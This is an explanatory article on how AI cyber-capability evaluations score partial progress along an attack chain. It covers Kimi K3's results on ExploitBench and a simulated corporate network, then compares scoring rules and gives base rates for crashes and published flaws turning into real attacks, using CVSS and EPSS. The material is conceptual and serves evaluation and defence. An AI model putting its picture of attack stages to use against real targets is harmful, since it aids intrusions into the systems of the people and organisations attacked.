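# Scoring partial progress along an attack chain in dangerous capability evaluations

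## What an attack chain is and how partial success is scored

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm or help someone else do it. In computer security, evaluators usually give the system a practice target, such as a program with a known flaw or a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. An attack on a real target takes several stages, and the attack chain is the sequence an attacker must complete to cause harm. In many test runs, the model completes only part of the chain. For example, it may crash a program without gaining control of it, or enter some machines but not the one that holds the data. Partial credit is any score given to an incomplete attempt like these. End-to-end success means completing every necessary stage and reaching the test's final objective.

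The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes both kinds of result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, published it a week after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build exploits from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web page code. Kimi K3 scored 32% but completed no exploits, while the most capable models completed 20 on average. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with a 32-step path to the final objective. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

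It is hard to judge from the 32% alone how dangerous the model is, because very different results can produce nearly the same score. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's results, describes the headline score as the average share of 16 flags that a model reaches. Each flag is a checked condition that proves a step, so 32% is about five flags per bug. A model that crashed the browser engine on all 41 bugs but went no further would earn five flags each time and score 31%. A model could also score 32% by gaining limited control of the engine on 18 bugs (nine flags each) and only reaching the flawed code on the other 23 (two flags each). Nine complete exploits (16 flags each) and 32 bugs at two flags each would give the same total. For Kimi K3, only the separate count of complete exploits rules out this last possibility.

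The result on the simulated network has a different weakness, which is that it rests on one success in ten attempts. An exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. If the successful run went all 32 steps and the average was 17, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. An attacker might accept a low success rate, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would bring at least one success 65% of the time, and attempts are cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, costs $46. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, any one of the nine failures might have ended the campaign. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network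 attack* noted that the completed run showed that the model could finish under test conditions, not how reliably it could attack real companies.

A middling score on a model that anyone can download may matter more than a high score on a model whose developer watches for misuse. The evaluators switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and alter it.

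### The stages of an attack

The table gives the stages in the order in which evaluators usually list them.

| Stage | What the attacker has | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Knowledge that a program contains a mistake | Evidence that an outsider can reach the mistake |
| Crash | An input that makes the program fail | Any assurance that the failure is useful |
| Proof of concept | An input or program showing that the flaw is real and reachable | Control over what happens next |
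| Exploit primitive | A limited, controllable ability, such as reading memory that should be out of reach | The access that the attack needs |
| Working exploit | Reliable access, at best arbitrary code execution (running commands of the attacker's choice inside the target program) | Anything beyond that program or machine |
| Movement through a network | Access to further machines and accounts | The thing the attacker came for |
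| Final objective | Stolen data, stolen money or a halted service | Nothing |

Real attacks do not always follow this order. Automated testing tools often produce a crash before anyone understands the flaw behind it, and an attacker with a stolen password can skip the first five stages. Sometimes an early stage is the whole attack. A crash that halts a hospital's booking system is harmful without any exploit primitive. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CVE-Bench, a test on 40 serious flaws in web applications, where making the application stop responding counts as full success.

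The number of stages also depends on the target. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) treats exploiting a web application as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the data or does not. A modern browser has layers of protection that an attacker has to defeat one after another. Lee and Brumley argue that crashing such a program and taking control of it require different skills, and that a test which records only the crash leaves out the hard part. Their argument is strongest for heavily protected software, where most of the work comes after the crash.

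### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

Security teams named the stages of intrusions well before anyone tested AI models on them. In 2011 three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out what became known as the Cyber Kill Chain. They took the term from US military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven ordered stages:

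1. Reconnaissance: the attacker selects and studies a target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packages an exploit with software for remote control.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: the attacker gains a channel for giving orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, damages or moves on to other machines.

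Hutchins and his co-authors called it a chain because a break at any one stage stops the whole attack. But a completed stage can keep its value after the attack fails, which matters for scoring. In their own example, defenders block an intrusion in December. In March the same attacker returns with the same exploit in new packaging and gets past the defences that had worked before, though a later defence still stops the attack. The attacker had kept a working exploit from the failed attempt. Hutchins and his co-authors point out that this reuse also helps defenders, because it makes the attacker easier to recognise.

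The other common vocabulary is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It groups techniques under tactics, and MITRE ATT&CK defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as getting into a network or gaining higher-level permissions. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Unlike the Kill Chain's stages, the tactics have no order, and a single intrusion may not include all of them, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A model that performs ten of the 15 has therefore not necessarily completed two thirds of an attack. The number of tactics can also change when attacker behaviour does not. MITRE's April 2026 *Updates* split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the total from 14 to 15. ATT&CK is useful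 for describing what a model did in a run, but it is a poor measure of how far the model got.

Kimi K3's two results cover separate parts of the Kill Chain. ExploitBench ends once the model has an exploit that works in the laboratory, and Lee and Brumley explicitly exclude weaponization. The Last Ones starts after an attacker has gained initial access to the network. Neither test covers delivery. Multiplying or adding the two scores would not give the odds that a whole attack succeeds.

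### Four scoring rules

Suppose a test has $n$ milestones that evaluators define and can check, the last of which is the final objective. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a run passed milestone $i$ and 0 if it did not.

All-or-nothing scoring records only $x_n$, whether the run reached the final objective. Yan gives the example of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, whose standard mode awards 1 for the correct secret string and 0 for anything else. Scores under this rule depend on which outcome is chosen as the final objective. CyberGym, a test on 1,507 flaws in open-source software, counts a crash as success. In ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws, the model starts with an input that already triggers the crash, which would earn full marks on CyberGym, and succeeds only if it achieves code execution.

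Counting milestones gives $\frac{1}{n}\sum x_i$, the share of milestones the run passed. ExploitBench calculates its percentage this way. Counting distinguishes a model that found the flaw but could not exploit it from one that found nothing, whereas scoring only full success would give both zero.

Furthest-stage scoring gives the highest-numbered stage a run completed, $\max\{i : x_i = 1\}$, often as a fraction of $n$. The "step 17" in the Kimi K3 assessment appears to be a furthest-stage score, while UK AISI's own charts for the same network show the average number of steps completed. The furthest step and the number of steps completed are the same as long as no run can skip a step. A variant reports how many runs reached a chosen stage. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of AI agents on long exploitation tasks, gives the share of runs that reached at least the second-highest of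 ExploitBench's five tiers, because several public models reach the tier below and then struggle to advance.

Weighted scoring gives $\sum w_i x_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are usually larger for later or more harmful stages. Evaluators can also base the weights on the target's value, as in SCONE-Bench, a test on programs that hold cryptocurrency, which adds up the simulated money that a model steals. A plain count of flags also weights each tier by its number of flags, though these weights may not reflect a judgment about harm. ExploitBench has two flags for reaching the flawed code, three for triggering the flaw, four for control inside the browser engine's protective boundary, five for control beyond it and two for taking over execution. The top tier, which matters most to an attacker, makes up 12.5% of the score, and the tier just below it makes up 31%.

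An invented run shows how much scores can differ between the rules. The test uses the seven stages in the table above, and the model starts with access to one machine. It finds a flaw in a server program, crashes the program and produces a proof of concept, but it never builds an exploit primitive or a working exploit. It then finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to enter a second machine. There it uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, before it finds the data. The evaluators weight the seven stages at 5, 5, 5, 15, 25, 20 and 25%.

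| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Final objective not reached | 0% |
| Count of milestones | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Furthest stage | Stage 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Weighted stages | 5 + 5 + 5 + 20 | 35% |

The choice of rule can also change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose a second model completes the first five stages, including the working exploit, but never leaves the first machine. It scores higher than the first model by count (71%) and by weights (55%), but lower by furthest stage (71% against 86%). Different weights can also reverse the order. If the evaluators had given 10% to the primitive, 15% to the working exploit, 40% to movement through the network and 20% to the final objective, the first model would lead by 55% to 40%. Both sets of weights are defensible, so anyone who publishes a weighted score should also publish the weights and the reasons for them.

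An attack can succeed without reaching every milestone. If the first model had found the data on the second machine, it would have achieved end-to-end success with only five of the seven milestones, because the password had made an exploit unnecessary.

Evaluators must also decide how to combine several attempts. Lee and Brumley's main results credit a model with every flag it reached in any of three runs on a bug, which helps show what the model can do at its best. The Kimi K3 assessment averages steps over ten runs, which is closer to what an attacker should expect from one try. Yan describes a third approach. MHBench, a test on simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, separately reports whether a model ever captured a critical asset, how many trials succeeded, and what share of all the assets the model captured across those trials. An average of 17 steps could come from ten runs that all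 stop at the same obstacle or from a few complete attacks among many early failures, which are very different situations for a defender.

### Measuring present danger and warning of later danger

People use partial credit to measure what a model can do to the world now and to warn of what its successors will do. A score can serve one purpose well and be nearly useless for the other.

The present danger of a partial success depends on whether the stage the model reached is useful to an attacker. That stage may be harmful in itself, as with a crash that stops a service. Or someone else may be able to finish the attack, in which case the model's crash saves a skilled person some work. Evidence for that has to come from people who actually try to finish, or from real attacks, rather than from a benchmark percentage. Lee and Brumley say that reading their own scores as a rate of real attacks would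 confuse reaching a capability with using it. Their test leaves out evading security software, keeping access afterwards, and coping with uncertainty about the software version.

The security company Irregular ran into this problem with the same model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made what the company calls meaningful progress on FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended research tasks on real targets, but produced no verified solutions. This result is weak evidence for or against present danger, because nobody tested whether a human expert could have turned the progress into an attack.

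A token limit can also make a test understate what a model can do today. Kimi K3 was limited to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A run that stops at step 17 because it ran out of tokens should therefore be interpreted differently from one that stops there because the model was stuck.

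Using partial progress to warn about successor models requires a record of how often, and how soon, models that got partway were followed by models that finished. Irregular's results are a small part of such a record. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, its suite of multi-stage attacks. A few months later, the leading closed models began to solve tasks in it, and nothing in the all-or-nothing scores had indicated that this was coming. Among models with public weights, GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation without solving any tasks, and then Kimi K3 achieved a verified solve. This is the pattern one would expect if partial progress gives early warning, but it is a single sequence involving models from two different companies, and there is no count of the cases in which early progress was not followed by a solve.

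In UK AISI's tests on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026, up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute says it cannot tell from such trajectories whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going. The distinction matters for forecasts because a general improvement in long tasks might solve the second problem but not the first. UK AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which gives defenders some time to prepare, but said the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

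Lee and Brumley treat their results as a forward indicator. They base this on the gap between public models, which mostly stalled inside the browser engine's protective boundary, and an unreleased Anthropic model that completed exploits on 18 of the same 41 bugs. This gap is a stronger basis for a warning than the public models' partial scores, because it shows that an existing model could already complete the remaining stages. What future models can do still depends on what developers choose to build. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks, a decision no one could have predicted from Kimi K3's 17 steps.

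## How often recorded crashes and flaws become attacks

How much a partial result matters depends on how often someone goes on to complete the attack. Security researchers' records give rough rates for how often a crash comes from a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and how often a published flaw is used in a real attack. Both rates are low on average, but the first varies about elevenfold with the type of crash, and the second depends heavily on whose count is used.

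### From a crash to an exploitable flaw

Most recorded crashes come from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Klees and colleagues, in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), explained that the number of crashes is a misleading measure of how well such a tool works, because many different inputs can trigger the same bug. If a program fails whenever an input is too long for the memory set aside for it, almost any long input will produce another crash. One tool can therefore find more crashes than another without finding more bugs. Researchers try to correct for this by grouping similar crashes, often by comparing the last few functions that ran before the failure. According to *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), that method can both undercount and overcount bugs, because different bugs can produce the same sequence of functions and one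 bug can produce several.

Even a correct count of bugs does not show how many of them an attacker could use. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) investigated this for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A service called syzbot fuzzes the kernel continuously, and by mid-2021 it had reported more than 4,000 bugs. It produced a new report in less than half a day on average, while a fix took 51 days, so developers had to choose what to fix first. Each report has an automatic label, but it describes only the first error because the fuzzer stops there. The bug may have worse consequences that the fuzzer never reaches.

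Zou and colleagues took 1,170 bugs whose labels suggested low risk and spent up to eight hours of computing on each, looking for those worse consequences. They counted a bug as high-risk if it could let an attacker write to memory that should be out of reach, redirect the kernel's execution, or make the kernel release memory it should have kept. These abilities are exploit primitives or close to them, and the team found that 183 of the bugs (16%) allowed at least one. The rate for fixed and unfixed bugs combined varied widely with the bug's first symptom.

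| First symptom in the crash report | Bugs examined | High-risk bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory that is out of bounds or already released | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Memory fault or failed internal check ("GPF" and "BUG") | 298 | 21 | 7% |
| Warning or information message | 585 | 25 | 4% |
| All | 1,170 | 183 | 16% |

A test that counts any crash as success, as CyberGym does, would give a model the same score for a bug from the first row as for one from the third, even though the first is about eleven times as likely to lead to an attack. Recording the type of crash is easy and makes the score much more informative.

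The 16% figure probably underestimates how many kernel crashes hide an exploit primitive. Zou and colleagues had already excluded bugs whose reports showed a serious consequence, and their tool could run out of time before finding a primitive. They also ran an extra search on only the fixed bugs, where the share was 18%, compared with 11% for the unfixed ones. But the 16% overestimates how many crashes lead to a working exploit, because an attacker would still have to defeat the kernel's other defences. The team does not claim that every high-risk bug is exploitable. Of the 183 bugs, 42 offered a way to redirect execution. The team tried a few of these by hand and produced three demonstrations that took control of the kernel's execution.

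A low-risk label can help an attacker, because developers work through the serious-looking reports first. For bugs involving released memory, developers took an average of 37 days to fix those labelled as writes, which look more serious, and 63 days to fix those labelled as reads. For out-of-bounds bugs, the averages were 29 and 89 days. A fix can still spread slowly when the bug has a serious label. Syzbot reported one bug that could give an attacker full control of most Android phones, and Linux developers fixed it within 52 days, but the fix took more than a year to reach Android. Google recognised how serious the bug was only after someone caught attackers using it.

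Most syzbot bugs never receive an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the standard public list of known flaws. Zou and colleagues requested identifiers for 32 of their high-risk bugs and had received eight by publication. Studies of real attacks nearly always start from the CVE list, so they leave out most of these crashes. Multiplying the 16% by the attack rate for published flaws would therefore not give the chance that a crash leads to an attack.

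### From a proof of concept to a working exploit

In *Expected Exploitability* (2021), Suciu, Nelson and colleagues studied 103,137 flaws published between 1999 and March 2020. They separated proofs of concept, which usually just make a program crash or hang, from functional exploits, which achieve the full harm the flaw allows and are roughly what this field otherwise calls working exploits. They found evidence of a functional exploit within a year of disclosure for 32,093 flaws (about 31%). Their sources recorded real attacks on 4,084 flaws (about 4%).

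Their data also give a rough rate for the step from proof of concept to functional exploit. Among flaws with a public proof of concept, about half also had a known functional exploit, averaged over all programming languages. The share was 30% for proofs of concept written in C, 49% for Python and 92% for Ruby. The Ruby figure is so high because many of those files come from Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, and were already functional. The true share could be higher, since some exploits stay secret or appear after the researchers stop looking. For proofs of concept that only cause a crash, it could be lower, because files like those from Metasploit raise the average.

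Earlier researchers predicted exploits from the existence of a proof of concept, which produced many false alarms. Suciu and colleagues got better results by analyzing what the proof of concept contained. Every exploit has to trigger the flaw first, so a complicated proof of concept suggests that the exploit will be complicated too, and some proofs of concept already contain parts that an exploit needs. The team trained a classifier on the code, technical write-ups and other public information, and updated its estimates as new material appeared. One month after disclosure, 86% of the flaws the classifier flagged had a functional exploit, compared with 49% for the best existing measure. An evaluator who records only that a model produced a proof of concept loses similar information.

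A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but failing to build one does not prove that it isn't, so flaws without a known exploit are harder to interpret. Suciu and colleagues found that their classifier lost little accuracy when evidence for 20% of the exploits was missing. This suggests that exploit predictions can remain accurate when records are incomplete, though it does not show how incomplete the records are.

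### CVSS and its discount for exploit maturity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US-based non-profit FIRST, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* divides the rating into three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and assume the reasonable worst case. Temporal metrics adjust for factors that change over time, such as the availability of exploit code, and environmental metrics adjust for a particular organisation's systems.

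The base score adds how much damage the flaw allows to how easy it is to exploit. For a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it, version 3.1 calculates

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

and rounds the sum up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 at worst. The other four values cover the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw easily, without an account and without a victim's help, and gain complete control of the component. The impact is then 5.87, and the exploitability is $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.89$. The sum is 9.76, which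 rounds up to 9.8.

Whether anyone has built an exploit affects the temporal score, not this calculation. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* defines the temporal score as the base score multiplied by exploit code maturity, remediation level and report confidence, again rounded up. With remediation level and report confidence at 1, the 9.8 flaw scores as follows.

| Exploit code maturity | Multiplier | Product | Temporal score |
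|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | 0.91 | 8.918 | 9.0 |
| Proof of concept | 0.94 | 9.212 | 9.3 |
| Functional | 0.97 | 9.506 | 9.6 |
| High, or not defined | 1.00 | 9.800 | 9.8 |

Going from no proven exploit to a mature one adds 0.8 points, and the flaw stays in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0, throughout. This suits a measure of severity, because the possible damage is the same either way. The multipliers would work poorly for partial credit, since a flaw with a proof of concept keeps 94% of the score, while only about half of the proofs of concept in Suciu and colleagues' data had a matching functional exploit. Many users never see even this small discount, because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where many people look up CVSS scores, does not keep the temporal score up to date.

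Version 4.0 renamed the temporal group "threat" and kept only exploit maturity in it, which is rated attacked, proof of concept or unreported. It also replaced the multiplication with a table of scores for combinations of metrics. If nobody fills in the threat metric, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* assumes the highest severity by default, so a flaw that nobody has checked for exploits gets the same score as it would if attackers were using it. The new version also has supplemental metrics, including whether an attacker could automate the attack, but these do not change the score.

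CVSS is not presented as a way to predict attacks, and it predicts exploits badly. Suciu and colleagues tried every possible cut-off on the version 3 exploitability score, and at most 19% of the flaws flagged at any cut-off had functional exploits. One Windows flaw they cite scored only 1.8 out of about 4, but someone published a proof of concept for it and attackers were using it within two days.

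### EPSS and the prediction of attacks

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe each published flaw being exploited in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and public exploit code. Its machine-learning model is trained on attack records that security companies collect with sensors on their customers' networks. EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do.

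Its developers judge it by two measures, which *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) defines. Suppose a company decides to fix every flaw above some score:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{attacked flaws that the company fixed}}{\text{all attacked flaws}}$$

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\text{attacked flaws that the company fixed}}{\text{all flaws that the company fixed}}$$

They also report effort, the share of all flaws that the company would have to fix. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which develops the model, compares a common CVSS rule with an EPSS cut-off that catches about as many attacked flaws.

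| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

These are the latest published figures of this kind. Version 5 came out on June 15, 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a single score for how well the model ranks attacked flaws above the rest. That score rose from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

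An independent test on new flaws gave much lower figures. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, to exclude later information. They then imagined a team with time to examine 5% of the flaws, and checked which flaws joined the US government's list of known exploited flaws in the following 180 days. For flaws published between March 17 and December 31, 2025, the team would have examined 1,919 out of 38,368. Choosing by EPSS would have caught 16 of the 40 flaws that later joined the list, and choosing by CVSS five. Twenty-one of the 40 would have been missed by both.

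EPSS therefore had 40% coverage at 5% effort, compared with about 75% at 6% effort in Empirical Security's figures. Its efficiency was 0.83%, compared with 47%. Part of the gap probably comes from which flaws each sample included. Empirical Security measured performance on flaws of all ages, including old ones with a long public history, while Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recent flaws and excluded those already on the government's list by day 30. They also defined an attacked flaw much more narrowly, since the government lists far fewer flaws than commercial sensors detect. Their lower figures are the better guide to whether a new flaw will lead to an attack serious enough for the government to list it. Those figures are uncertain, though, because 16 out of 40 is consistent with true coverage from about 25% to 57%.

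CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws share the score of 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to break ties by publication date, which filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine of the 40. In a second sample, from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 flaws and EPSS three, but a different tie-break could have reversed the order. That sample is too small to show that EPSS has lost its advantage.

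### The share of published flaws that attackers use

Published estimates of how many flaws attackers ever use range from 0.5% to almost 15%, mainly because they count different things.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. An exploited flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, affects systems relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure, and has a fix or workaround. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) counted 1,228 entries in December 2024, when there were about 260,000 published flaws. Private companies keep longer lists. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports on one from the security company VulnCheck.

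| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, December 2024 | Flaws on its list, out of all published flaws | 0.5% |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | Flaws newly known to be exploited, relative to flaws published in the period | 1.4% |
| Suciu and colleagues, 1999 to 2020 | Flaws with reports of real attacks | about 4% |
| Mell and Spring, January 2025 | Expected number, for flaws published since March 2023 | 1.5% |
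| Mell and Spring, January 2025 | Expected number, for all published flaws | 14.6% |

Empirical Security's figures for the share of published flaws ever exploited differ. In announcing version 5, it put the share at about 1 in 40, or 2.5% (Empirical Security, 2026). Elsewhere it reports more than 17,000 exploited flaws, which would be at least 5% of the 318,000 flaws that version 5 covers. The lower figure may describe a shorter period. A range of 2% to 5% is a reasonable summary of the exploitation people have detected, but anyone using it should state whose list it comes from.

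Mell and Spring's estimates come from a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which they developed at the US standards agency NIST and CISA. It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a probability that someone has already observed an attack. If $p_i$ is the score at the start of each successive 30-day window, scaled down for an incomplete last window, then

$$\text{LEV} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i).$$

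They give the example of a WordPress plugin flaw published in May 2023. Across 20 monthly windows, its EPSS score never exceeded 0.16. Multiplying the probabilities of no attack in each window gives 0.30, so the flaw's LEV is 0.70, meaning it was probably attacked at some point even though the risk in any one month was small.

The formula treats the months as independent, which may be wrong. If no criminal group cares about the plugin one month, probably none will the next, and the true probability is then below 0.70. The estimate can also be too low, because EPSS does not use past exploitation as an input and so underrates flaws that attackers have already used. Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound for this reason, but they list the independence assumption as a possible source of error and say that the margin of error is unknown. Their 14.6% for all flaws also relies on older, less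 accurate versions of EPSS, so it deserves less weight than the observed counts.

Mell and Spring compared LEV with CISA's list and found that flaws with an LEV above 0.1 made up less than 60% of the list. They attribute this to the very large number of flaws with low probabilities. Attackers will use some of these, and the scores cannot identify which. Any single partial result that is followed by an attack only a few percent of the time has the same weakness. It can help estimate how many attacks will follow from a thousand such results, but it gives little idea of which results will lead to them.

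Since June 2026, a US government directive from CISA (2026) has set the urgency of a fix by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the directive replaces two earlier ones, including the one on internet-accessible systems. Urgency now depends on both the stage an exploit has reached in the attack chain and the value of that stage on a particular machine.

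### Time from disclosure to attack

If attackers need months to turn a published flaw into an attack, defenders have time to install the fix. Garrity's data cover 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. For 23.4% of the flaws, evidence of exploitation appeared on or before the day of publication, so defenders had no warning. This share was 29% in 2025, and *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 23.6% in 2024, so it shows no clear trend.

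*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) measures time to exploitation using the European Union's vulnerability database. The median was near 550 days at every level of CVSS severity for flaws published between 2019 and 2021, but between three and 11 days for flaws published between 2024 and 2026. A curve fitted to the yearly medians falls below one day in 2026 and reaches one hour in 2030.

Much of this fall may come from grouping flaws by publication date. The database snapshot dates from July 1, 2026, so a flaw published in May 2026 could appear among the exploited ones only if attackers had used it within two months, whereas a flaw from 2019 had seven years to qualify. Recent groups are therefore bound to look fast. The older times may also be too long, because the EU data use the date a catalogue registered an attack, which can be well after the attack began. Garrity's median partly avoids the first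 problem, because it groups flaws by when the attacks appeared and so includes recent attacks on old flaws. But it also changes when attackers simply shift attention between old and new flaws.

Counting attacks within a fixed period gives a fairer comparison. Garrity found that about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. Reports of attacks can arrive late, so the latest number may still rise. So far, the evidence that attackers in general have become much faster is weak. Some attacks are very fast, however, and EPSS scores are often poor predictors of them. In the EU data, 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10%.

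### Unseen attacks and circular evidence

All of these rates depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. Some of the other 49 may have fallen outside the agency's scope, but a study that counts every flaw missing from the list as unattacked will still mislabel many.

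EPSS also has the opposite problem, because its records count attempts whether or not they succeed. Mell and Spring point out that automated scanners may keep trying a flaw that every relevant system has already patched, which produces plenty of exploitation activity but no harm. A high EPSS score therefore predicts that someone will try to exploit the flaw, but it doesn't estimate the chance that an intrusion will succeed, let alone that the attacker will reach the final objective.

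Serious attackers can also skip the public stages. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware first came to light because attackers were already exploiting them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. For these flaws, researchers following the usual sequence of disclosure, proof of concept and exploit would have seen the attack first or missed the exploit entirely. New data can also change the scores. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that scores shifted when its developers added thousands of flaws used in ransomware and malware to version 4. The flaws had not changed, but the model was now learning from attacks missing from its earlier data.

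Published exploit code raises a flaw's EPSS score and also makes attacks easier, so a high score may partly reflect the same event that brings the attacks. The score still works for a company deciding what to patch today, but it is less useful for judging a new AI result, because a model's private proof of concept has received none of the public attention that EPSS relies on. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw whose EPSS score was 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after a month. CISA listed it about seven weeks later. The higher score was a useful warning, but it relied on information that did not exist when the flaw first appeared.

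Studies that look up scores after an attack can make this problem worse. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) found much higher EPSS scores among actively exploited flaws, with a median of 73%. Unless the scores date from before the attacks, this difference may partly reflect what people learned from the attacks. The same study found that CVSS and EPSS scores rise together, but this agreement is not independent confirmation because EPSS uses CVSS metrics as inputs.

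Outsiders can do little to check how large these effects are. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that FIRST publishes the general methods behind EPSS but not the underlying data, model or code. CERT/CC, a long-established US centre for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, called the process behind version 2 opaque and warned that the donated data could disappear if a few key contributors withdrew. AI has added another source of error. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, and much of the growth came with AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which did not work. Counting those that did not work as progress along the chain would overstate the danger. Version 5 of EPSS has a better classifier for published exploit code, which should help.

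### Base rates from a time when exploits were scarce

Most of the historical rates come from a period when building a working exploit required a skilled person's time. Attackers may have ignored 95% of published flaws because exploiting them was not worth the work. If AI makes exploits much easier to build, the old rates could be far too low.

Suciu and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that the rise would be proportional. Of the 32,093 flaws with known functional exploits, only 4,084, about one in eight, had reported attacks. If a lack of exploits had been the only obstacle, we would expect attackers to have used many more of them. As a rough illustration, if every published flaw had a functional exploit and attackers used one in eight, the share of attacked flaws would rise from 4% to about 13%. The real figure could be lower, because people presumably built exploits for the most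 attractive flaws first. It could be higher if unseen attacks were common, or if AI also reduced the labour of choosing targets and running intrusions.

Attackers also have alternatives to exploits, such as stolen passwords. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon data in which attackers exploited a flaw in 20% of breaches and abused login credentials in 22%. The paper argues that cheaper discovery of new flaws therefore does not increase attackers' capability proportionally, especially since many attacks use known flaws that system owners have not patched. This is a good argument about new flaws, but it is less reassuring about known ones, because an AI model that quickly turns a published flaw into a working exploit would help attackers strike before owners install the fix.

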